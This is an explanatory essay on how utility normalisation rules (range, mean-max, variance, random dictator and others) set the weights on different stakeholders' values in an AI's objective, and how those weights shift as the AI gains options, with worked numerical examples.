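# How the weights on different people's values change as an AI gains options

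## What does it mean to put different people's values on one scale?

An artificial intelligence (AI) that acts for several people has to handle their disagreements. Members of a household want different things from a shared assistant, and patients and surgeons may want different things from a system that ranks candidates for a transplant. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) argues that aligning an algorithm with human wishes becomes a problem of social choice once its decisions affect more than one person. Social choice is the field that studies how to turn many people's preferences into one collective ranking. A simple method is to score each possible course of action for each person, add the scores and choose the course with the highest total.

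Adding up people's scores is meaningful only if the scores share a scale. People's preferences do not come with one, so someone has to build it. Many methods measure each person's values against the best, worst or default outcome the AI could bring about. With these methods, the scale changes when the AI becomes able to do more, so a person's values may count for more or less than before even though nobody's preferences have changed.

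### Utility has no natural unit

Economists describe a person's preferences with a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that such numbers exist for anyone whose choices among lotteries (gambles that yield outcomes with known probabilities) satisfy four axioms of consistency. Such a person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, the average of the outcomes' numbers weighted by probability.

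The numbers carry some information about strength of preference. Suppose Ana finds a library exactly as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of a park and a 40% chance of a clinic. If the clinic is assigned 0 and the park 10, the library must be assigned 6. But Ana's choices don't determine whether the park should be 10 or 1,000, or the clinic 0 or −50, because multiplying all the numbers by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change which choices they predict.

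This freedom is harmless with one person but can determine the outcome with two. For example, an AI might choose what to build on a vacant lot for Ana and a neighbour, Ben. Ben likes the clinic best, the park least, and the library exactly as much as an even chance of the clinic or the park.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Total | Total with Ben's numbers doubled | Total with Ben's numbers halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
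| Park | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Library | 6 | 5 | **11** | 16 | 8.5 |
| Clinic | 0 | 10 | 10 | **20** | 5 |

The library wins in the first column of totals, the clinic in the second and the park in the third, by 10 to 8.5. But all three columns describe the same two people, who would accept and refuse the same gambles in all three. The library wins only when the multiplier on Ben's numbers is between 0.8 and 1.2.

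Adding 100 to each of Ben's numbers, however, would raise every total equally and leave the order unchanged. Ranking options by their totals therefore requires everyone's numbers to have the same unit, but not the same zero point. The economist Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the example of a spare concert ticket. To give it to the friend who would enjoy it most, one has to compare how much each friend would gain, regardless of who is happier to begin with. Harsanyi thought that people can make such comparisons, with errors, from what they know of one another's psychology, and that philosophers and economists had greatly exaggerated the difficulty. Where that knowledge is missing or disputed, the common unit has to be set some other way.

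### Harsanyi's theorem

Why add utilities at all? The best-known reason is a theorem from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. The philosopher Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it with three conditions:

1. Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility.
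2. The collective ranking obeys them too.
3. The collective ranking respects unanimity. If lottery A is at least as good as B for everyone, A ranks at least as high, and if A is also strictly better for someone, A ranks strictly higher.

Any collective ranking that meets these conditions is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, with a positive weight on each.

In rough outline, unanimity requires two lotteries that give everyone the same expected utility to rank equally, so the collective value of a lottery can depend only on the individual expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is the average of what the two lotteries would give them. The collective value is also an average of the two lotteries' collective values, because the collective ranking obeys the axioms too. A function that always preserves averages in this way is linear,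 so the collective value is a weighted sum of the individual expected utilities, possibly plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

This argument does not determine the weights, as Peitler and Schlag (2024) point out in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* before adding their own axioms to determine them. Greaves writes the result as an unweighted sum, but it holds only for suitably chosen utility functions, so the weights are set by the choice of units. In the vacant lot example, the park, the library and the clinic each rank first under some set of positive weights, and every resulting ranking satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI that acts for everybody and likewise concludes that the AI maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities, with weights that the theorem does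 not supply.

Theorists still disagree about how to construct a common scale. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) derives a unique collective ranking once everyone's utility is in a common unit, but finds that there may be several such units, and therefore several equally justifiable rankings. Some critics reject the theorem's conditions. Greaves notes, for instance, that someone who values equality for its own sake has a principled reason to reject unanimity over lotteries. Such a critic would object to adding up utilities even if they were in a common unit.

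### The shared objective

A *normalisation* is a rule that fixes the unit of each utility function so that one can add them. To write it down takes a little notation. A *stakeholder* is any person, group or moral theory whose values enter the sum. A *policy*, π, is a complete plan of action that the AI could follow, and the *menu*, M, is the set of policies that it is able to carry out. Let u₁(π) be the first stakeholder's expected utility if the AI follows π. The normalisation divides this by a *normaliser*, N₁(M), which measures how much the first stakeholder has at stake on the menu. The AI then looks for the policy with the highest value of

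W(π) = a₁u₁(π)/N₁(M) + a₂u₂(π)/N₂(M) + … + aₙuₙ(π)/Nₙ(M).

Somebody assigns the weights a₁ to aₙ before normalising. They might all be equal, or they might be larger for stakeholders who represent larger groups. Stakeholder i's *effective weight* is aᵢ/Nᵢ(M), the amount that one original unit of that stakeholder's utility adds to the sum. Only the ratios between effective weights matter, because multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of the policies.

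The most familiar normaliser is the range, which is the utility of the stakeholder's best option on the menu minus that of the worst. Ana and Ben both have a range of 10, so with equal assigned weights of 1, each has an effective weight of 1/10, and the library wins. If Ben doubles all his numbers, his range doubles too, so the change cancels out, as intended. Other normalisers include the gain from a *baseline*, or default policy, to the stakeholder's best policy, and the spread of utilities across the whole menu. If a stakeholder is indifferent among all the options, the range is zero and can't be used as a divisor, but that stakeholder has no preference to count.

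Some normalisers do not depend on the menu of achievable outcomes. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) represents each stakeholder by a list of coefficients on the features of an outcome. It scales each list so that the squares of the coefficients sum to one, then averages the lists. The paper notes that one could instead make the coefficients themselves sum to one. Neither rule depends on the menu, but someone must still choose between them, and the choice changes how much each person counts. Relative to someone who cares about a single feature, someone who cares equally about two carries about 41% more weight under the first rule than under the second.

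In this notation a more capable AI is one with a larger menu. The simplest model assumes that every policy open to the weaker system stays open and that new ones join them. Each stakeholder's best option can then only improve and the worst can only get worse, so ranges grow or stay put and never shrink. If they all grew by the same factor, the old options would keep their order. That order can change only when some ranges grow by a larger factor than others. (Real systems also lose options, for instance when their owners add restrictions, or discover that a plan they had counted as possible is not.)

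### Weight and influence

A stakeholder's effective weight does not measure their power over the decision. Suppose the AI becomes able to put a full hospital on the vacant lot, worth 2 to Ana and 40 to Ben in their original units. Ana's range stays at 10, but Ben's grows from 10 to 40, so Ben's effective weight falls from 1/10 to 1/40. Even so, the hospital, Ben's favorite, has the highest total at 1.2, followed by the park at 1, the library at 0.725 and the clinic at 0.25.

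Among the old options, the park now ranks above the library, although neither Ana nor Ben has changed their opinion of either. This is called *menu dependence*, which means that the ranking of two options depends on which other options are available. But Ben now gets the best option on the menu, even though his weight has fallen sharply.

*Influence* concerns what the AI ends up doing. One way to measure Ben's influence is to take the value to Ben, in Ben's own units, of the policy the AI chooses, and subtract the value to Ben of the policy it would have chosen if it had left Ben out of the sum. Without Ben, the AI would build the park on either menu, and the park is worth 0 to Ben, so Ben's influence is 5 units on the small menu and 40 on the large one. Ben's influence rises even though Ben's weight falls, because the new option is worth so much to Ben that it has the highest total even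 with each of Ben's units counting for less.

A weight can also change without changing the decision. In the original example, Ben's weight could rise or fall by almost a fifth and the library would still win. At the edge of that range, even a tiny further change would switch the decision. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who has written at length on combining utility functions, observes more generally in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the normalised sum varies continuously with the underlying data, but the best policy typically does not.

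Equal ranges also do not guarantee proportionate influence. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe Sophie, who has 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. A murderer comes to the door, and a lie would save Sophie's family. Range normalisation gives both theories the same distance from top to bottom. The absolutist theory puts the lie at the bottom of its scale, while the family's lives take up a minute part of the utilitarian scale. Sophie must therefore tell the truth, and would have to even with 0.000001% confidence in the absolutist theory. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reject range normalisation for this reason, because they judge a method by whether it gives theories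 held with equal confidence equal influence over decisions.

### Where the question arose

Armstrong, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and William MacAskill had worked together on this problem for a single agent who is unsure which moral theory is true. Average utilitarianism values the average welfare of a population, and total utilitarianism values the sum. If the agent adds the raw numbers from both theories, total utilitarianism tends to determine the choice whenever large populations are possible, even if the agent thinks it very unlikely to be right. Armstrong concluded that the search for a principled normalisation had in a sense failed, because no method was clearly better than the rest in every way. He thought equalising the range of the theories' values had surprisingly good formal properties, while the other three tentatively favoured equalising the variance.

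A commenter raised the worry about capability in January 2019, in response to *Synthesising divergent preferences*, a forum post by Armstrong about merging one person's conflicting intuitions on population ethics. The post used range normalisation, scaling each theory by the range from the worst policy the person could follow to the best. The commenter asked whether "best" meant the best that a human could realistically manage or the best that an unbounded optimiser could. Switching from the first to the second might multiply one theory's range by billions and another's by only two. Armstrong chose the realistic reading. The commenter objected that the scale would then depend on how capable the human is, so an AI would derive different values from two people who differed only in capability.

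Armstrong replied that the normaliser is supposed to work this way. It measures how much difference it makes to a utility function whether the person works for it or against it, and that difference is large if the person is about to program an AI. This explains the dependence but doesn't show that it is harmless. How harmful it seems depends on what one thinks a normalisation is for. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord distinguish three possible purposes: to describe how strongly different people really feel, to limit the sway of extreme preferences for the sake of fairness, and to reach an equitable agreement where no true rate of exchange exists. The commenter's objection looks decisive if the purpose is the first, because Ben does not care any less about a clinic when a hospital becomes possible. A scale that tracks what is at stake is easier to defend for the other two.

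The same formula works for a group of people and for a single agent who is unsure which moral theory is right, and MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord call the two problems "formally analogous". The assigned weights express how much each person ought to count in the first case, and how strongly the agent believes each theory in the second. The analogy has limits, because people can be treated unfairly and it is doubtful that a theory such as Kantianism can. People may also hold out for better terms, make threats, or lie about what they want. Armstrong suspected that a normaliser that takes the worst possible outcome into account invites extortion. Range normalisation stops Ben from gaining by doubling all his numbers, but Ana can still gain by misreporting one of hers. If she claims that the hospital is no better than the clinic, the hospital's total drops from 1.2 to 1, which ties it with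 the park. If a coin toss then decides between them, the result is worth 6 to Ana on average, compared with 2 if she reports honestly.

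## How far do the weights move when the menu grows?

When a hospital became possible on the vacant lot, Ben's range grew from 10 to 40 and Ana's stayed at 10. One of Ana's units had counted as much as one of Ben's, and now it counted as much as four of his.

To state this in general, write wᵢ for stakeholder i's effective weight, aᵢ/Nᵢ, and suppose that the larger menu multiplies the normaliser Nᵢ by a *growth factor* gᵢ. The effective weight becomes aᵢ/(gᵢNᵢ), so the weight of stakeholder 1 relative to stakeholder 2 changes as follows:

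new w₁/w₂ = old w₁/w₂ × g₂/g₁.

The ratio stays constant only if both normalisers grow by the same factor. Otherwise the person whose normaliser grows more loses relative weight. The assigned weights don't appear in the last term, so starting with a larger assigned weight doesn't change the proportion a person loses.

Growth factors multiply over time. If Ana's range doubles with each of ten upgrades to the AI and Ben's never changes, her weight relative to his falls to 1/1,024 of its starting value. If the AI renormalises after every upgrade, the final weights depend only on the final menu, not the order in which options arrived.

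Whether a shift in the weights changes a decision depends on the options being compared. Ana prefers the park to the library by 4 of her units, and Ben prefers the library by 5 of his. Adding the hospital raised Ana's relative weight enough for her 4 units to outweigh his 5, so the park now ranks above the library. The library already ranked above the clinic, and because Ana likes the clinic least, her added weight widened that lead.

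### A shift of four billion

The commenter who raised the worry about capability under *Synthesising divergent preferences* in January 2019 gave a numerical example comparing two moral views that one person might hold. The first is total hedonic utilitarianism, which values the sum of all pleasure minus all suffering. With unlimited power, the best policy on this view would convert the whole universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and the worst would fill it with "dolorium", the equivalent for suffering. A person with more realistic power might control one eight-billionth of the universe, roughly an equal share for each human alive. Total utilitarianism values every further share as much as the last, so moving from that share to the whole universe multiplies the range between the best and worst policies by 8 billion.

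The second view has strongly diminishing returns, so each further share adds much less than the one before. The commenter guessed that its range might grow by a factor of only 2, or perhaps 100. By the formula above, the weight of total utilitarianism relative to this view falls by a factor of 4 billion if the range grows by a factor of 2, and by 80 million if it grows by a factor of 100.

Those two guesses require returns to diminish very quickly. A utility equal to the logarithm of one plus the amount of resources fits between them. When the share grows 8-billion-fold, the range of this utility grows about 33-fold if the realistic share is one unit, and about 10-fold if it is ten units. The range of a square-root utility, another common example of diminishing returns, grows by a factor of about 89,000. Total utilitarianism would then also lose relative weight by a factor of about 89,000,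 which is enormous but far less than 4 billion.

The size of the shift also depends on the units used to measure it. In the original units, offsetting a given loss to the second view now takes 4 billion times as much pleasure as before. But the total pleasure at stake has grown 8-billion-fold, so the required compensation has halved as a fraction of everything total utilitarianism has at stake. The first figure will alarm someone who thinks of a utilitarian unit as a fixed quantity of pleasure, while someone who thinks each view has a claim on a certain fraction of the AI's effort will look at the halving.

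Armstrong's reply, that the scale should reflect everything at stake, fits the second attitude. His post *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* expresses the same idea with a thought experiment. If a nemesis who wants the exact opposite of what you want were about to control every decision, you would give up some of your own utility to take control yourself. Range normalisation divides your utility function by the most you would give up. A total utilitarian would give up 8 billion times more for control of the universe than for control of one person's share, so the divisor has to be 8 billion times larger.

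However, these payments are in each person's own utility, which nobody can transfer to anyone else. Treating two people's maximum payments as equal is therefore a choice about how to compare the two people, and someone who thinks one of them has more at stake can reject it.

Armstrong considered a measure that doesn't refer to the best and worst policies. It involves describing concrete examples to people and seeing how strongly they approve or disapprove. He objected that this doesn't correct for scope insensitivity, the tendency to react about as strongly to a small number of victims as to a vastly larger one. A total utilitarian who reacts with similar horror to a thousand deaths and a billion would not get the weights that total utilitarianism calls for. Such ratings would be stable partly because people ignore the size of the stakes.

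The commenter pointed out that the weights also depend on whose reach counts as realistic, which could be that of the person whose values the AI is combining, a typical human, or the most capable human alive. Armstrong chose the first and assumed that everyone else would act as they would have anyway. The range can then grow because that person gains leverage over the world, even if the world has no more resources than before.

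Half of the total utilitarian's range in this example comes from a universe of dolorium, which no sensible compromise would select. Economists use the term *relative utilitarianism* for ranking options by the sum of range-normalised utilities. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that Kenneth Arrow observed in 1951 that this normalisation makes the ranking sensitive to dominated options, those that are worse for someone and better for nobody than another option on the menu. The weights could therefore shift even if an AI gained only the ability to do terrible harm.

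### Dividing a growing resource

The arithmetic so far has described weights, but people care about what they get. The following example is an original calculation, not a published result. An AI divides R units of some resource, such as computing time, between Carla and Dan. Carla's utility equals the amount she receives, x. Dan's is ln(1 + y), where y is the amount he receives, so he values his first units far more than his later ones. Their assigned weights are equal.

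Each of them does best by receiving everything and worst by receiving nothing, so Carla's range is R and Dan's is ln(1 + R). Under range normalisation the AI maximises

(R − y)/R + ln(1 + y)/ln(1 + R).

Giving Dan a little more costs the sum 1/R per unit and adds 1/[(1 + y) ln(1 + R)] per unit. The AI keeps transferring until the two are equal, which happens at

y = R/ln(1 + R) − 1.

With 10 units to divide, Dan gets 3.17, or 32%. With 1,000, he gets 143.7, or 14%. His share falls by more than half even though his weight relative to Carla's rises by a factor of about 35. His relative weight rises because Carla's range grows 100-fold and his grows only 2.9-fold.

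Suppose instead that the designers compute the weights once, when R is 10, and never change them. Carla's units keep a weight of 1/10 each, and Dan's keep a weight of 1/ln(11), or about 0.42. The next unit of resource adds more to the sum if it goes to Dan until he has 3.17 units, and the rest goes to Carla. Dan therefore gets 3.17 units whether R is 10 or 1,000, and when R is 1,000, Carla gets 99.7% of the resource.

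| Units to divide | Dan's amount, renormalised | Dan's amount, weights frozen at 10 units | Rise in Dan's relative weight since 10 units, renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.17 (32%) | 3.17 (32%) | none |
| 100 | 20.7 (21%) | 3.17 (3.2%) | 5.2 times |
| 1,000 | 143.7 (14%) | 3.17 (0.32%) | 35 times |
| 1,000,000 | 72,381 (7.2%) | 3.17 (0.0003%) | 17,357 times |

Neither arrangement is neutral, and Dan's share shrinks under both. Freezing the weights keeps the exchange rate between Carla's and Dan's utilities constant, so everything beyond the first 3.17 units goes to Carla. Renormalising keeps their ranges equal, and Dan's share shrinks much more slowly, falling below 5% only when there are about 485 million units to divide. To hold his share at 32% as R grew from 10 to 1,000, his relative weight would have to rise about 76-fold. Renormalising raises it 35-fold, and freezing doesn't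 change it. The two best-known bargaining solutions give Dan a somewhat larger share, but it also shrinks.

One argument for renormalising is that both people gain when the menu grows. Carla goes from 68% of her range to 86%, and Dan from 60% to 72%. With frozen weights, Dan gains nothing when the resource grows 100-fold. But Carla would get 141 more units with frozen weights than with new ones, so she has a reason to block renormalising.

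The allocation also depends on when the designers freeze the weights. If they compute the weights for 1,000 units and the AI turns out to have only 10, Dan gets all 10. His relative weight is so high that even the tenth unit adds more to the sum if it goes to him than if it goes to Carla. Freezing on a large menu favours people with diminishing returns, while freezing on a small one favours people whose utility rises steadily with resources.

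These numbers make the commenter's complaint about human capability more concrete. Suppose two people each give equal weight to a value like Carla's and a value like Dan's, but one could command 10 units of resources in life and the other 1,000. An AI with 1,000 units sets its weights based on what its user could have achieved. It devotes 0.3% of its resources to the value with diminishing returns for the less capable person, and 14% for the more capable one.

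The baseline matters too. Suppose each person's normaliser is the gain from an equal split to having everything. For Dan this gain hardly depends on R, because doubling a large amount adds about 0.69 to its logarithm. His share then stays at about 72% whether there are 10 units or 1,000, which leaves Carla worse off than she would be under the equal split.

### What frozen weights do to moral uncertainty

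Carla's 99.7% resembles the way total utilitarianism tends to dominate when an agent weights the raw values of rival moral theories by their probabilities and adds them up. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, show that the pull towards the total view strengthens as more lives are at stake, and that it also favours critical-level views, which count only the welfare in each life above a fixed threshold. The total view's stakes grow in proportion to the number of lives, so if the exchange rate between theories doesn't change, theories whose stakes grow more slowly eventually have almost no effect.

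Something similar can happen when an agent learns about the world without gaining new abilities. In *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?*, Dai (2014) considered a "moral parliament", Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's model in which delegates represent different moral theories. Dai suggested that the delegates might trade votes across universes that can support different amounts of computation, and that these trades would reduce concern about astronomical waste, the value lost by leaving the resources of space unused.

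Dai later put the problem to Armstrong in terms of normalisation, in a comment on *Best utility normalisation method to date?*. In the example, an agent computes the weights from expected utilities before it knows how big the universe is. If the universe turns out to be bigger than expected, almost all of the agent's effort goes to total utilitarianism, and if it turns out to be smaller, almost none does.

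Suppose the AI is equally likely to have 10 units or 1,000. Carla's expected range is then 505 and Dan's is about 4.65. Weights based on these ranges give Dan the first 107.5 units and Carla the rest, so she receives 89% of the units if there are 1,000 and none if there are 10.

Armstrong's tentative answer was to normalise separately for each possible size. He noted that total utilitarianism then gets less weight in large universes and more in small ones. In the example, Carla would get 86% of the 1,000 units and 68% of the 10. This avoids the extreme result but, as Armstrong saw, the result no longer represents the stakeholder's original preferences over gambles, because each case is divided by a different number. Carla is indifferent between an extra unit when there are 10 and an equally likely extra unit when there are 1,000. An AI that normalises the two cases separately treats the first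 as 100 times more valuable to her.

### When moving weights keep shares stable

The logarithm makes renormalising look like a partial remedy, since Dan's share shrinks either way. With other utility functions it keeps shares exactly constant. In another original calculation, replace Dan with Eva, whose utility is the square root of the amount she receives. Her range is √R. If s is her share of the resource, then Carla gets 1 − s of her range and Eva gets √s of hers, so the AI maximises

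1 − s + √s.

The sum no longer contains R and is highest when √s is 1/2, so Eva gets 25% whether the AI divides ten units or ten trillion.

Eva's weight relative to Carla's is √R, which rises 10-fold as the resource grows from 10 units to 1,000 and keeps rising without limit. These changes in the weights keep the shares stable. If the designers had frozen the weights at 10 units, Eva would get 2.5 units on every larger menu, which is only 0.25% of 1,000. Freezing would therefore shrink Eva's share as the menu grew, although a person who saw only the weights might conclude that renormalising was steadily shifting the AI's loyalty from Carla to Eva and that freezing would stop the shift.

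The same thing happens whenever Eva's utility is a fixed power of the amount she receives, with an exponent between 0 and 1. Her share depends on the exponent but not on R. It is 13% for an exponent of 0.2 and 35% for 0.9. Multiplying the resource by a factor multiplies the utility of every share by the same number, which normalisation cancels. Dan's logarithmic utility doesn't have this property. Over larger amounts, it behaves like a power with a smaller exponent, so his share declines as R grows.

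A small change in weights can determine who gets the entire resource. If Carla and Eva each valued every unit equally, every split would produce the same normalised total, so raising Carla's relative weight by 1% would give her the whole resource. A large change can also have no effect. If Eva wanted exactly three units and had no use for more, she would get three whether there were 10 units or 1,000, and whether the weights were frozen or renormalised, even though renormalising would raise her relative weight 100-fold.

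Modest wants take few resources to satisfy only if the parties can share, though. In a hypothetical case without sharing, the total utilitarian from the 2019 example faces someone who wants the universe left untouched, and the AI must either use everything it can reach or leave all of it alone. As its reach grows from one eight-billionth of the universe to the whole, the utilitarian's range grows 8-billion-fold and the other person's doubles. If the AI renormalises, each side has one full range at stake, and the assigned weights alone determine the choice. If it keeps the old weights, the utilitarian wins even with an assigned weight a billion times smaller than the other person's.

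## Which new options change which normalisation?

The hospital on the vacant lot lowered Ben's weight because it became his best option, and range normalisation depends only on each person's best and worst options. Other rules scale people's values by other features of the set of options, so other additions change the weights. Under some rules, the weights change when the AI learns a new variant of a plan it already had, or when it becomes able to do something that nobody wants.

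### Six normalisers

| Rule | Normaliser for each stakeholder |
|---|---|
| Range | utility of the best policy minus utility of the worst |
| Mean-max | utility of the best policy minus the average over all policies |
| Variance | standard deviation of utility over all policies |
| Mean absolute difference | average gap in utility between two policies drawn at random |
| Random dictator | utility of the best policy minus the average over all stakeholders' favourite policies |
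| Frontier range | highest utility on the Pareto frontier minus the lowest |

The averages and the standard deviation require a probability for each policy. If there are finitely many policies, a simple choice is to make them all equally likely, as Armstrong suggests in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*.

In 2000, the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed range normalisation as a way to treat rival moral theories equitably. Armstrong's favourite among the simple rules was mean-max, which measures how far an agent with a single goal has to move the world to get from a random outcome to the best one. In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, he describes it as the most utility you would give up to take over decisions from a random process. The mean absolute difference is what you would give up, on average, to get the better of two randomly drawn options rather than the worse. Variance depends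 on squared utilities and has no such interpretation, so its defenders argue for it on other grounds.

Armstrong later found random policies hard to define. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, he notes that an AI producing random text will generate some commands more often than others because they are easier to type. It is also unclear whether an option that leads to twenty further choices should count once or twenty times when another option leads to none. And a random policy includes actions every stakeholder would reject.

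His replacement, the random dictator, picks a stakeholder at random, with probabilities equal to the assigned weights, and follows that stakeholder's favourite policy. The AI uses this procedure only to set the point from which it measures each person's possible gain. Suppose each of n people has a different favourite, worth 1 to that person and 0 to everyone else, and a further option is worth 0.5 to everyone. A random dictator would never choose the shared option, but the shared option's normalised total is n/2 times that of any favourite, so the AI chooses it whenever n is more than 2.

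Frontier range is the difference between a person's best and worst results among options on the Pareto frontier, which here includes lotteries. An option worth 0.45 to each of two people is off the frontier if a coin toss between two other options would give each of them 0.5. Finding the frontier requires knowing everyone's utilities, and so does applying the random dictator rule. Under the other four rules, each person's normaliser depends only on that person's utilities.

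### An option nobody wants

Options A, B and C are worth 1, 0.6 and 0 to stakeholder 1, and 0, 0.5 and 1 to stakeholder 2. The two stakeholders are assigned equal weights. All six rules choose the compromise, B, which wins as long as one of stakeholder 1's units counts for between 0.83 and 1.25 of stakeholder 2's. A would win if stakeholder 1's units counted for more than this, and C would win if they counted for less.

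The AI then gains option D, which is worth −9 to stakeholder 1 and 0.5 to stakeholder 2. B is just as good as D for stakeholder 2 and far better for stakeholder 1, so nobody has a reason to ask for D.

| Rule | Stakeholder 1's relative weight before D | After D | Choice before D | Choice after D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1.00 | 0.10 | B | C |
| Mean-max | 1.07 | 0.18 | B | C |
| Variance | 0.99 | 0.09 | B | C |
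| Mean absolute difference | 1.00 | 0.10 | B | C |
| Random dictator | 1.00 | 1.00 | B | B |
| Frontier range | 1.00 | 1.00 | B | B |

No rule chooses D, but four of the six switch from B to C, which was stakeholder 1's worst option before D became available. So merely being able to harm someone can lower that person's weight in ordinary decisions.

D can have this effect without being a catastrophe. Range normalisation switches to C if D is worth less than −0.2 to stakeholder 1. Mean-max, variance and mean absolute difference switch to C if D is worth less than 0 to stakeholder 1, and B and C tie if it is worth exactly 0.

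The result depends on stakeholder 2 being indifferent to what D would do to stakeholder 1. Suppose instead that stakeholder 2 cared about stakeholder 1, so that we added half of stakeholder 1's utility to stakeholder 2's. D would then be worth −4 to stakeholder 2, whose range would grow from 0.5 to 5. Stakeholder 1's range also grows tenfold, so the relative weights would not change, and range normalisation would still choose B. It therefore shifts weight away from potential victims, and from people horrified by what an AI could do to them, towards people who don't mind. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) finds the related problem that range normalisation makes society's comparison between two people depend on how much a third person cares about others.

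A commenter on Armstrong's post similarly complained that range normalisation gives overwhelming weight to moral theories under which bad events happen not to matter. The commenter proposed making an extra dollar equally valuable under every theory. D would not change the weights under this rule, because the ability to harm someone doesn't change what a dollar can do for them. But the commenter then noticed that if a theory has diminishing returns, spending less on it makes each further dollar more valuable, which lowers the theory's weight. The agent then spends even less on it, and in the limit spends nothing.

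D is both a new worst option for stakeholder 1 and a dominated option, and these two features affect different rules. The next table shows which new options change the normalisers. A duplicate is an option that gives every stakeholder the same utility as an existing one.

| Rule | New best for someone | New worst for someone | Duplicate | Dominated option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | yes | yes | no | only if it is a new worst |
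| Mean-max | almost always | yes | usually | usually |
| Variance, mean absolute difference | almost always | almost always | usually | usually |
| Random dictator | yes | only if it is someone else's favourite | no | no, if ties are broken sensibly |
| Frontier range | yes | only if it is undominated | no | no |

Tie-breaking matters if D is worth 1 to stakeholder 2, the same as C, instead of 0.5. D is still dominated, but stakeholder 2 now has two favourites. If a coin toss decides which favourite the random dictator uses, stakeholder 1's relative weight falls to 0.18 and the AI chooses C. Breaking ties in favour of undominated options avoids this.

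Some normalisers can also shrink when options are added, though the range never does. If the AI offers stakeholder 1 a new favourite worth 1.01, in addition to A, B and C, the average rises by more than the maximum. The mean-max normaliser then falls from 0.47 to 0.36, so stakeholder 1 gains weight. Under range normalisation, the same addition would reduce stakeholder 1's weight by about 1%.

### Duplicates and irrelevant details

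Adding a second copy of A to the original three options doesn't change anyone's best or worst result, but it raises stakeholder 1's average and lowers stakeholder 2's. Under mean-max, stakeholder 1's relative weight rises from 1.07 to 1.79, and the AI chooses A instead of B. Whoever draws up the list of options could therefore favour stakeholder 1 by describing A in two ways. Variance normalisation also depends on the number of copies, but here the relative weight changes by only 2%.

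An AI can gain near-duplicate options by noticing more, even if nobody adds them. Suppose an AI will face one of two equally likely decisions: whether to build a road, which matters only to Ana, or whether to build a school, which matters only to Ben. Each project is worth 1 to the person who wants it. A policy specifies what to do in each case, and variance normalisation gives Ana and Ben equal weights.

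Now the AI learns to tell whether the road proposal is printed in black ink or blue. Nobody cares about the ink, but the AI now has policies such as "build the road if the ink is blue". If the two colours are equally likely, these mixed policies give Ana an expected utility halfway between building and not building, which reduces her standard deviation by a factor of √2. Ben's doesn't change, so Ana's relative weight rises by 41%. If the AI could distinguish 100 equally likely shades of ink, her relative weight would rise tenfold, even though the AI could do no more for her than before. Under range and mean-max, her weight would stay the same, because her best, worst and average expected utilities across the policies would not change.

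The ink is one of Armstrong's examples of an irrelevant detail, along with the exact colour of light from a distant star. *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* states the requirement as an axiom: if the difference between two observations is irrelevant, making one of them impossible should not change the normalisation. Variance and mean absolute difference violate this axiom, which Armstrong considers a big worry because one could no longer ignore irrelevant variables.

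Armstrong also tested whether a rule gives a utility function and its reverse the same unit. Range normalisation passes this test and is unaffected by duplicates and irrelevant details, so he says it has surprisingly good properties for such a crude rule. Mean-max passes only the test on irrelevant details, while variance and mean absolute difference pass only the reversal test. The random dictator, which he devised later, is unaffected by duplicates and irrelevant details. These tests cover little, though, because range normalisation passes all three and, as D shows, still lets an unwanted option determine the choice.

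### The argument from equal say

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord rejected range normalisation in Sophie's case because it failed their test of equal influence, the principle of equal say. They apply the same test to patterns of preference that some rules treat unfairly. For example, one theory might value nine options at 1 and the tenth at 0, while another values the nine at 0 and the tenth at 1. The two are mirror images, but mean-max gives the first a normaliser of 0.1 and the second 0.9, so each unit of the first counts nine times as much.

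Range normalisation treats those two theories alike but handles another pair badly. One theory puts half of 100 options at 0 and half at 1. Another puts 98 options at 0.5, one at 0 and one at 1. Both have a range of 1, but the first has a full unit at stake in about half of all possible choices between two options, while the second values the two options equally in nearly all of them. Range normalisation therefore lets the first theory dominate. Variance normalisation makes each unit of the second count about seven times as much as a unit of the first, which partly compensates for how rarely the second ranks one option above another.

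They then give two formal arguments. The first treats a theory's utilities as the coordinates of a point, with one coordinate per option. A theory that is indifferent between all options has equal coordinates and no influence on the decision, so one can measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest point with equal coordinates. With ordinary straight-line distance, each coordinate of that nearest point is the theory's average utility, and the distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's utilities. Theories therefore have equal influence when their utilities have equal variance.

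But the result depends on how one measures distance. If distance is the largest gap in any single coordinate, the same argument supports range normalisation. If it is the sum of the gaps, the argument supports a rule based on the average distance from the median. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord find straight-line distance the most natural because it treats all directions alike, but they grant that it is "not obviously correct" here.

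The second argument uses voting power, the chance that one vote decides an election. Adding a tiny amount of confidence in one theory reverses the overall ranking of two options only if the other theories were almost evenly balanced between them. The wider the gap between the two options in the theory's own utility, the larger the imbalance the added confidence can overcome. If we know nothing about what the other theories favour, the chance of a reversal is therefore proportional to the gap. Equalising this chance across theories gives the mean absolute difference rule.

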